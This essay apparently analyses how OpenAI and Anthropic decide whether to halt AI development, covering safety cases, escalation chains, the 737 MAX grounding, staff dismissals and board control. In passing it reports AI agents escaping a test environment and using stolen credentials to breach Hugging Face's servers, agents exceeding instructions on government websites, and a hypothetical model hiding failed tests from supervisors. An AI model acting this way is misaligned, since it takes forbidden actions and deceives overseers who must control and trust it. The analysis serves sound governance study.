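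All of these decisions in 2025 added safeguards. None stopped development or kept a model from the public, so they are weak evidence of how the companies would decide on a halt. A false alarm would mean wasting some engineering work and computing power and refusing some legitimate requests, so even a small probability of danger justified the safeguards. A company can accept those losses and still demand much stronger evidence before it stops training.

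#### Astra

OpenAI faced a similar choice in August 2026, with more at stake. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" when a model reaches the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

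OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on the night of August 6, after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and it planned to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

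Measured from those evaluations to the conclusion of August 6, the delay was a few days. The decision stopped part of Astra's training and internal use. The public did not yet have access. Eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements but that a significant number of workloads were still on hold.

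On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that finding, it would have started the pause 25 days later and kept the model under weaker controls in the meantime.

OpenAI also stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks that summer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused aspects of development over safety, and noted that its framework had committed it to a pause at Critical. But OpenAI says the two weeks began with a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, so it is not clear that the threshold triggered the pause. OpenAI has since set a default that reverses the burden of proof for its most serious monitoring alerts as well. Staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30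 minutes that the alert is false.

### Safety cases

A developer that has to prove safety can present its proof as a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Some regulators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms require safety cases. The developer breaks its overall claim into narrower claims that would together establish it, and attaches evidence to each. A critic can then dispute a particular claim instead of arguing about whether the system is safe in general.

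OpenAI asks for much of this in the internal report that it requires on a model's safeguards. The report should list the ways in which severe harm could happen and match each one to safeguards, with evidence of how well they work, an estimate of the remaining risk and any notable limitations. To argue that a model will not cause severe harm on its own initiative, for instance, staff could claim that

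- it cannot carry out the necessary tasks by itself;
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm;
- people and other AI systems would detect and stop harmful actions; or
- it lacks the permissions and connections to act.

The claim that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous is usually the easiest to support, but it gets weaker with each generation. Anthropic expects this in its recommendations on AI sabotage. The argument may at first be simple and rest mostly on what the models cannot do, but as the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers will probably have to combine restricted access and monitoring with evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive or sabotage.

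Testing alone cannot support a claim that failures are extremely rare. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent trials without a failure, and about three million to be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million trials. Safety cases for rare catastrophes must therefore also rely on reasoning about how the system works, and experts can disagree about that reasoning for a long time.

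For now, a company can set its own burden of proof and also judge whether it has met it. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation to senior management. Anthropic recognises that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties determine which arguments are adequate.

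### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) applied both burdens of proof to the Boeing 737 MAX. The agency's acting head told Congress that a manufacturer must show that an aircraft complies with safety rules before it enters service (Elwell 2019, in *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX*). The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017, after a process that took five years and included 297 test flights. It delegated part of the work to a unit inside Boeing.

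Proof of safety did not prevent the crashes, partly because Boeing had evidence that the FAA did not see. MCAS, an automatic system on the plane, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as "catastrophic", but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

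Once the plane was in service, the burden of proof shifted to anyone who wanted to ground it. A MAX flown by Lion Air crashed on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions on MCAS to their flight manuals, but let the plane keep flying. In February 2019, the agency's head of aviation safety told members of Congress that the crash was a "one off" and blamed the pilots' poor performance.

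An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. Two days later, Elwell said in a statement that the FAA's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft" and that no other country's regulator had provided data that would justify action. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that more than 40 countries had taken the plane out of service by then, and World of Aviation's *US FAA says no basis to ground Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) reported that about half the world fleet was grounded.

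The FAA grounded the plane on March 13. Its *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) cited new evidence from the crash site and refined satellite data. Elwell later explained that the wreckage showed how the aircraft was configured just after takeoff, which, together with the flight path, indicated "some similarities" between the crashes. The similarities were enough for the FAA to want to investigate a possible shared cause. It had not proved that the plane was dangerous, so the standard it finally applied was weaker than its statement of the day before had suggested.

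Some FAA engineers had recommended grounding the plane sooner, during the investigation, because the crashes looked alike, according to a later report by the Transportation Department's inspector general (Shepardson, 2023, *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*). On March 12 one engineer estimated in a draft analysis that the risk was more than 13 times the agency's guideline. An official noted that this implied a 25% chance of an accident within 60 days. The engineer never finished the analysis and managers did not review it, because the agency lacked detailed flight data. Since the standard for grounding was proof of danger, the missing data favoured continuing to fly.

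The FAA had some grounds for waiting. Wallace reports in *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers’ 737 Max grounding recommendation* that other data suggested the two crashes did not involve the same system, and that the inspector general found the agency had followed its typical processes, which he called outdated.

The delay was three days from the second crash and 135 days from the first. The halt applied to flights by US airlines and in US territory, which is equivalent to halting public access to an AI model. If the risk was steady, a 25% chance of an accident in 60 days is about 0.5% a day. The three-day wait therefore carried about a 1.4% chance of another crash somewhere in the world, minus whatever risk other countries had already removed by acting first.

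The draft figure also shows why a record without accidents is weak evidence of safety. Even if the risk was as high as the engineer thought, there was a 75% chance of no crash in the next 60 days. Two months without a crash would therefore have provided only 0.29 nats of evidence for safety, a tenth of what Wald's test requires at 5% error rates and far less than investigators learned from the wreckage in three days.

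After the grounding, the burden of proof returned to those who wanted the plane to fly. Elwell told Congress that the MAX would return only when the FAA's analysis indicated that it was safe. The grounding lasted 20 months, until November 18, 2020, when FAA chief Steve Dickson signed the order lifting it. Someone deciding whether to halt a system should therefore also ask what restarting it will require, because that largely determines how much harm a false alarm does.

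### Objections to precaution

The main objection to precaution is that halting development can also harm people. A halt can deprive patients or network defenders of a useful system, and this harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people who suffer it. Since halts can carry serious risks of their own, a rule against taking any serious risk would also forbid many of them.

Halting can be expensive and can delay useful work. Shepardson puts Boeing's losses from the crashes and the grounding at more than $20 billion. OpenAI argues that models such as Astra should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and a delay postpones that help. OpenAI's August pause also affected safety research, because the company had to move safety and alignment projects, along with other work, to more secure systems.

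One reply is that the cost-ratio rule already counts these victims in *C*. The objection defeats a form of precaution that assumes halting does no harm, but otherwise it depends on how bad a needless halt is compared with continuing when the danger is real. To justify continuing at a 10% probability of danger, someone would have to argue that the needless halt is at least a ninth as bad. That could be true of a long halt to a widely used medical system, but it is much harder to believe of a two-week pause in training when the danger is a global catastrophe.

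For the MAX, a 25% chance of an accident would justify a 60-day grounding if another crash would be more than three times as bad as grounding a safe plane. If Boeing's losses are spread evenly over the 20 months, 60 days cost the company about $2 billion, so the harm from another crash would have to exceed $6 billion. That is plausible, given the deaths and the damage to Boeing, but not obvious. The calculation also leaves out the effects on airlines and their passengers.

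Another reply is that a halt is usually reversible, while a catastrophe is not. A mistaken halt only delays most of the benefits. This is a strong argument for short halts, but people who die waiting for a treatment do not benefit from its later release, and a halt that officials call temporary may last 20 months. Narrow halts delay fewer benefits. OpenAI let work on Astra continue wherever it met the new security requirements, and a company can stop training without withdrawing its existing models.

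Competition can make it harder for a single developer to justify a halt. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could be less safe, though it says this situation has not yet arisen. In the cost-ratio rule, *L* should include only the loss that a halt would prevent. If rivals would cause nine tenths of the harm anyway, *L* falls from 99 to 9.9, and the probability that justifies a halt rises from 1% to about 9%. Every developer can make the same calculation about the others, so they may all continue even when it would be better if they all stopped.

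## Escalation steps in developers' safety frameworks

Anthropic's policy makes it harder for the company to justify a model by arguing that it adds little danger because rivals have similar ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide alone whether a model's risks are acceptable, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if comparison with other developers plays "a major role" in the case for moving forward.

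OpenAI's escalation chain includes an advisory committee, but the final decision again belongs to the chief executive. Neither company's framework sets a time limit for deciding whether to halt training, internal use or public access.

### A warning at Anthropic

If an Anthropic engineer found that a model already in internal use had been hiding failed tests from its supervisors, her warning would normally go into the next Risk Report. Staff comment on each draft, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The two officers receive these comments with the draft, so they see objections even if the drafters disagree with them.

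The warning could go unpublished for about seven months, because each Risk Report covers Anthropic's models only as of a particular date, which was July 15 for the August 2026 report. If the engineer had found the problem on July 16, Anthropic could have left it out of that report and published the next one as late as mid-February 2027 without breaking the schedule for Risk Reports. The company would have to publish an analysis sooner only if it determined that the model's risks significantly exceeded those it had already analysed publicly.

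Anthropic can act earlier. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about developing and deploying models, so the engineer could take her evidence straight to the officer, who could presumably block further internal use. But the policy does not describe this route or specify how quickly the officer should respond. Anthropic can also start using a new model internally between Risk Reports, but it must then explain in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

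Anthropic staff who think the company has broken its own policy can report this anonymously through a formal channel, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to protect the person who reported from retaliation. The board receives an update on all such reports every quarter, and hears sooner about any that the company has substantiated and judged to involve a material safety risk. In March, Anthropic (2026) announced more reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally about possible violations. But a model can become dangerous without anyone violating the policy, and staff might then have nothing to report through this channel.

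Employees can also check the finished report, and at least 200 of them must receive it without redactions. Before July, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to get the full text, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the evidence was highly sensitive and the company was growing. The rest now get a version with minimal redactions.

When the policy requires an external review, the reviewers' comments could come more than five weeks after the two officers approve the report. Anthropic hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the trust begin.

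### A warning at OpenAI

OpenAI divides its rules between two documents. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers the most severe risks, meaning harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that it "remains the foundation" of the company's approach. The Frontier Governance Framework, published the same day, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers smaller disasters, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

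Before a launch, OpenAI staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders from different departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert attempts at misuse or laboratory studies by outsiders. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also receives a report on the planned safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or propose different safeguards or conditions.

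The group can therefore ask for more evidence at two stages. Suppose the capability stage takes 20 days and the safeguards stage 25, and the group sends back half the files it sees at each. Only one file in four gets through without a return, and the expected delay is

20 / (1 − 0.5) + 25 / (1 − 0.5) = 90 days,

twice the minimum of 45. OpenAI can shorten this because it starts work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal determination.

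Whether a slow review is dangerous depends on what continues in the meantime. OpenAI cannot release a new model to the public, or start using a significant new agent meant only for internal use, until the review is over, so delay keeps a possibly dangerous system out of use. But training can continue. OpenAI's duty to halt development at the Critical level does not clearly apply while the review group is still collecting evidence, so OpenAI's early pause of some work on Astra may have been voluntary.

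The advisory group only makes recommendations. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes final decisions within the group. Leadership can decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The group therefore cannot block a launch by withholding its advice or delay an urgent halt by being slow to meet.

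The board's Safety and Security Committee, which sits above the chief executive, can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. Anthropic's policy does not mention a power to reverse decisions, though its board can presumably instruct the chief executive.

OpenAI's procedure for decisions that depend on competitors is less demanding than Anthropic's. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase. The framework does not require the board to approve the change.

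#### Emergencies

OpenAI (2023) set up the advisory group in the first version of its framework, which also included a fast-track process and safety drills. Under the fast track, which is still in place, the company can ask the group to process a report urgently if a severe risk develops rapidly, and the chair should work with leadership on any immediate response.

OpenAI has kept its emergency procedure, but its staff may now rarely practise it. In its list of changes for 2025, the company wrote that it would "deprioritize" drills and instead continuously try to break its safeguards. These attempts show whether a filter or monitor works. A drill can also show whether staff know whom to call at night, and whether the person who answers is willing to stop a training run on incomplete evidence.

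OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes another route, an incident response plan. A warning can come from automated monitors, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether it counts as an AI safety incident, assess its severity and notify the appropriate teams. Response teams investigate the incident's cause and extent, and contain the incident if necessary. OpenAI then works on longer-term fixes and checks whether it must report the incident to the authorities.

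This plan would probably suit the engineer's discovery better than a review by the advisory group, because the model is already in use. But OpenAI has published only an outline of it, without saying who can order a halt or how soon they must decide.

The same framework has a provision that could shorten later disputes. When OpenAI judges a model's risks acceptable, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. If staff wrote, for example, that their judgment depended on a monitor catching nearly all attempts at concealment, they would reopen the decision after one well-documented failure. If the condition were vague, they would have to argue about its meaning during the emergency.

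### Limits on reporting and limits on deciding

The table lists the time limits in Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's two frameworks.

| Company | Action | Time limit | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report | 3 to 6 months | Previous report |
| Anthropic | Publish a Risk Report once its coverage date has passed | 30 days | Coverage date |
| Anthropic | Publish an analysis of a much riskier internal model | 30 days | Determination |
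| Anthropic | Send a report to outside reviewers | 1 week | Board and trust receive it |
| Anthropic | Obtain the reviewers' comments (a request) | 30 days | Reviewers receive it |
| Anthropic | Update the board on staff reports of violations | 3 months | Previous update |
| Anthropic | Commission an outside check on procedures | About 1 year | Previous check |
| Anthropic | Decide whether to halt | None | n/a |
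| OpenAI | Decide whether to update the safety report on a top model | 6 months | Regular schedule |
| OpenAI | Publish material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework | 30 days | Change |
| OpenAI | Assess the Frontier Governance Framework | 12 months | Date the relevant law or code took effect, then yearly |
| OpenAI | Review the Preparedness Framework | 1 year | Previous review |
| OpenAI | Report an incident to the authorities | Set by law | Set by law |
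| OpenAI | Complete a fast-track review | "Urgently" | Request |
| OpenAI | Decide whether to halt | None | n/a |

The companies set numerical deadlines only for reports, reviews and documents. For steps closer to a halt, they use words such as "promptly", "urgently" and "immediate". These words express an intention but don't set a date after which a company has broken its promise.

OpenAI's six-month check comes closest to a deadline for deciding, because the company must assess its most capable models on a schedule. But it only has to decide whether to update a document, and it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This exception is reasonable for updating a document, since the new model will need its own report, but a similar exception for halts would let a company ignore a danger whenever a more capable model was nearly ready.

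OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most serious monitoring alerts sets a deadline for stopping, but it is not in either framework. The rule covers particular activities, and OpenAI has not set a similar limit for deciding whether a whole model is too dangerous to keep training.

Without a deadline for decisions, outsiders also have less to check. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third party to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could find that a Risk Report was late, but if the chief executive spent three months considering a warning, the reviewer would have no time limit to judge that against.

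### Where a warning can stall

People at both companies can delay a warning without breaking a rule. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves development decisions, interprets the policy and receives complaints about violations. The officer would presumably also judge whether comparison with rivals plays a "major role" in a case, and therefore whether the board and the trust have to approve it.

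OpenAI's advisory group decides whether an ambiguous case falls under the Preparedness Framework. It also tries to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. This is sensible when the group is choosing between two filters, but it discourages the group from recommending a halt to development, which is about the most disruptive recommendation it could make.

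A company can put off a duty that depends on a determination by delaying the determination. Anthropic partly solved this problem in late 2025 and early 2026, under the previous version of its policy. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every later model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026, it determined that the next model, Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for automated research then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It is usually easier to tell that one model is more capable than another than to show that it has crossed a threshold, so the company would have found the reporting duty harder to postpone.

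The current policy similarly requires Anthropic to publish a new analysis when it publicly releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model that only its own staff use, the 30 days start when the company determines that the risks are significantly greater, a judgement that is more open to dispute.

A warning can also reach a company's executives and have no effect. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According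 to the letter, which cites *The New York Times*, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

If this account is right, months passed between the employees' warning and the July pause in some of OpenAI's most advanced training. But it's not clear that this was deliberation delay. The executives may have quickly made a binding decision to continue, in which case the delay was short and the result was a miss. Or they may have explained why they were busy and never decided. A rule requiring a written decision would distinguish the two cases and show who had accepted the risk.

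### The dismissals at OpenAI

An escalation chain also depends on employees willing to start it. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

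OpenAI says the three broke its confidentiality rules. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said an internal investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct. On October 9 it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not published details of the violations. Constantin writes that the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

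The researchers gave their account on October 8 in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking to the press and say they do not believe they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The three say in the letter that the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while Korbak worked on it, and that he tried to follow the rules as they stood.

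Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter says he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. After accidentally opening a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

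Outsiders cannot tell which account is closer to the truth. A company has good reasons to control information about unreleased models, and disappearing messages make it hard to establish what someone shared. But OpenAI's accusations are too general to check, and if its rules were changing during the investigation, an employee could have broken one without realising.

The effect of the dismissals on the remaining staff matters more for deliberation delay than the reason for them. Suppose three employees notice the same warning sign and each independently has an 80% chance of reporting it. The chance that all three stay silent is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If fear lowers each person's chance of reporting to 40%, the chance that all three stay silent rises to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. Real colleagues' decisions are not independent, because they hear the same news about dismissals and may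 all become cautious together, which would make silence more likely.

Korbak and colleagues say this is already happening and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Their evidence is what they have heard from inside the company, and they have an interest in how people see their dismissal. Even so, fear would be a natural reaction. Employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs, but not exactly what the three did wrong. At least one of the three says the reason was contact with an outside evaluator.

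OpenAI also appears to have listened to its researchers shortly before the dismissals became public. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on September 28 the company said it was delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns its researchers had raised. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The company had already paused training of its most advanced models the week before.

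Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a possible violation through the company's Raising Concerns Policy, and OpenAI promises to investigate. Staff can also ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. The framework does not explain what they may tell an outside evaluator, so this formal channel would not have removed the uncertainty about contact with outsiders. The three researchers asked OpenAI to clarify what staff may share and to keep its promise to embed outside auditors in the company.

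Anthropic's policy goes further in protecting people who speak publicly. The company promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns about it. This promise covers agreements not to criticise the company, but leaves open when an employee may share confidential evidence. The House Democrats asked OpenAI for a stronger commitment, that it would not fire whistleblowers for sharing safety information.

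### The case for discretion

Anthropic's experience shows how fixed time limits can cause problems. An early version of its policy required thorough evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished one set three days late and said the extra time had improved the evaluations. It also found that the schedule led teams to prioritize frequency over quality, and it extended the interval to six months.

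Rushed testing can do more harm than a short delay, because staff who lack time to find the best way to prompt a model will underestimate what it can do and may pass a dangerous one. Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as having the model reason step by step. But the move from three to six months between evaluations also meant that a dangerous capability could go undetected for longer. If such a capability is equally likely to appear at any time between evaluations, the average wait for the next evaluation rises from six weeks to three months, unless another rule triggers a test sooner.

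Fixed thresholds can also be set at the wrong level. Anthropic once planned to require stronger safeguards if a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and act autonomously. By October 2024 it had decided that those abilities, at the level it first described, called for more testing instead. If a model had reached the threshold before this change, the company would have had to add safeguards that it later decided were not justified.

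Discretion also lets a company stop when its framework doesn't require it to. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models on September 25, only hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. The incidents dated from the summer, so the delay from the first evidence was much longer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework didn't require the pause, because its halt rule depends on a model's capabilities and the concern here was the agents' behavior.

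These are good reasons not to fix the outcome in advance, but weaker reasons to leave the timing open. A company could promise that a named executive would record whether to halt training, internal use or public access, and why, within three days of a written warning from any employee. The executive could still decide to continue. Counting the three days from the warning would prevent the company from gaining time by postponing a determination.

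Such a rule would have drawbacks. Staff might flood executives with weak warnings, so the company would need someone to screen them, which could cause new delays. Executives with three days to answer might also say no by default when the evidence was incomplete. A provisional decision with a fixed date for reconsidering it would reduce that problem and give staff time for the careful tests that Anthropic found it could not rush.

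## Boards, trustees and shareholders

A board can overrule a chief executive who keeps a dangerous model running, and Delaware law lets it do so within hours. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware corporations. But their directors get most of their information from the executives they would overrule. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, staff and investors forced it to reverse the decision in four days.

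### How fast a board can act

Once a director learns of the danger, someone has to call a board meeting. Delaware's corporation statute sets no minimum notice and leaves it to each company's bylaws, which often require about 24 hours for a special meeting. A court can void the decisions of a special meeting if a director didn't get the required notice. But directors can waive notice, and attending without objecting counts as a waiver. Directors can also attend by phone or video.

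Unless a company's own rules differ, a quorum is a majority of all board seats, normally including empty ones, and decisions need a majority of the directors present. On a seven-seat board, four directors can therefore hold a meeting, and three of them can order a halt to training, internal use or public access.

Directors can also act by email without meeting, but only if they all agree. So they cannot use this method to overrule a chief executive who sits on the board, as Dario Amodei does at Anthropic and Sam Altman does at OpenAI.

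| Route on a seven-seat board | Directors who must agree | Shortest likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Special meeting with 24 hours' notice | 3 of 4 present | About 26 hours |
| Immediate meeting, if all waive notice | 3 of 4 present | 1 to 2 hours |
| Written consent | Every sitting director | Under an hour |

Delaware also has looser rules for emergencies such as an attack or an epidemic. The company then has to notify only the directors it can feasibly reach. These rules apply when the disaster makes it hard to assemble a quorum, so an alarming test result would not trigger them.

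### Why boards take longer

A board can't meet about a danger it doesn't know about. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Anthropic's board also usually learns of risk decisions after they are made.

The executives' own information may also be getting worse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. The company added that its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline". A director who asks whether a model is safe may therefore get an answer that rests partly on work by similar models.

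Directors who distrust management's account will want outside advice, and they have legal reasons to seek it. In 1985 Delaware's Supreme Court held Trans Union's directors liable for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting with almost no preparation. Lawyers have advised boards to document their deliberations ever since. But most large companies now shield directors from paying damages for carelessness, and directors may rely in good faith on reports from officers and experts. A quick halt therefore carries less legal risk than a nervous director might think. The same protection also covers a director who accepts management's assurance that nothing is wrong.

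Directors can also face lawsuits for ignoring danger. In 2021 a Delaware court let shareholders pursue a claim that Boeing's directors had failed to oversee aircraft safety before and after the first 737 MAX crash. The case settled for $237.5 million.

Anthropic's directors have further protection because the company is a public benefit corporation. According to its prospectus, they must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. That makes it hard for a shareholder to win a lawsuit over a halt that cost money. A lawsuit over a decision to continue would be about as hard to win, since the directors could say they had weighed the same interests differently.

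### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a model's public release until the company has addressed safety concerns. OpenAI gave the committee this power, "along with the full board", in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) and restated it in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. It did not mention a similar power over training or internal use, although the full board could presumably stop either.

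In 2024 the committee had four members, led by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Under Delaware's default rules, three members would be a quorum, and two of those three could carry a vote. Company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. Members also receive regular technical reports and talk to the safety teams, which gives them a second source of information, but they still depend on staff to report problems between releases.

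The committee is not publicly known to have used its power to delay a release. It reviewed the safety assessment of the o1 model in 2024, and OpenAI launched the model. In 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release, citing confidentiality. The committee may have been involved in the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, but Beaumont reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to its researchers' concerns, and a company can delay its own product without pressure from its board. The committee's record therefore can't show whether it would overrule management or how long that would take.

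The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of OpenAI's restructuring, objects that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. The overlap should make it quicker to brief both boards, but nearly everyone reviewing the company's decision for the foundation would already have taken part in it. The critics also doubt that a few part-time directors can oversee safety properly.

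### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic divides control of its board between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors (four of seven). The seven founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and so lets them elect the other three. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, kept this structure.

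Anthropic's trust cannot simply order a halt. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions, but the trust's only known direct veto covers cases that rely heavily on comparison with rivals. In other cases, the trustees have to persuade the directors or replace them.

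Replacing directors could be slow even if the trustees agreed at once. They would have to find candidates willing to take the job in a crisis, and the new directors would have to learn the facts. The trust's chair runs a global health organisation, and the other trustees in October were a former Federal Reserve chairman, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist. The trustees would probably want technical advice before removing anyone over a disputed test result.

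According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, the trust had filled only three of its four seats in October 2026, which weakened its position. If those three directors had wanted a halt and the other three had opposed it, the motion would have tied and failed. Before the company went public, the chief executive could also break ties. The opponents could have blocked the meeting altogether by staying away, because Delaware's default quorum was four. With the fourth seat filled, the trust's directors could have met and won a vote on their own.

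But the trust does not fully control all four seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report based on TechCrunch's coverage, explains that one is a "designated" seat. If the trust picks a new director for it, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the question to an employee vote. If the employees kept the designated director in place, that director and the founders' three would make a majority of four. This fits the conclusion in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

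| Who | Power to impose a halt | Power to prevent or reverse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Can order one | Can refuse or lift one unless the board objects |
| Board majority | Can order one | Can order work to resume |
| Trust | Can replace directors, with limits on one seat | Same, plus a veto in cases that rely on comparison with rivals |
| Founders | Elect three directors, one short of a majority | Same |
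| Employees | May vote on the designated director | Same, and can threaten to leave |
| Public shareholders | Almost none | Almost none, but can sell |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if most of Anthropic's founders can't agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. Public investors would then influence a vote they normally cannot affect. The founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

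### The cost of stopping

Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about $184 million a day, so halting public access to all its models for 30 days would cost about $5.5 billion in revenue. Mowshowitz puts the company's funds at $131 billion before its share sale, which raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Anthropic could therefore afford a month's halt, though it might not win back every customer.

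A halt lasting years would be much harder to afford. Rijo reports that Anthropic has purchase commitments and leases of $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, over about two decades. Spread evenly, the payments would come to about $45 billion a year, and Anthropic would presumably owe most of that whether or not its models earned anything. A halt to training would not affect current sales at first, but Anthropic would be paying for computers it could not use as planned while its rivals improved their models.

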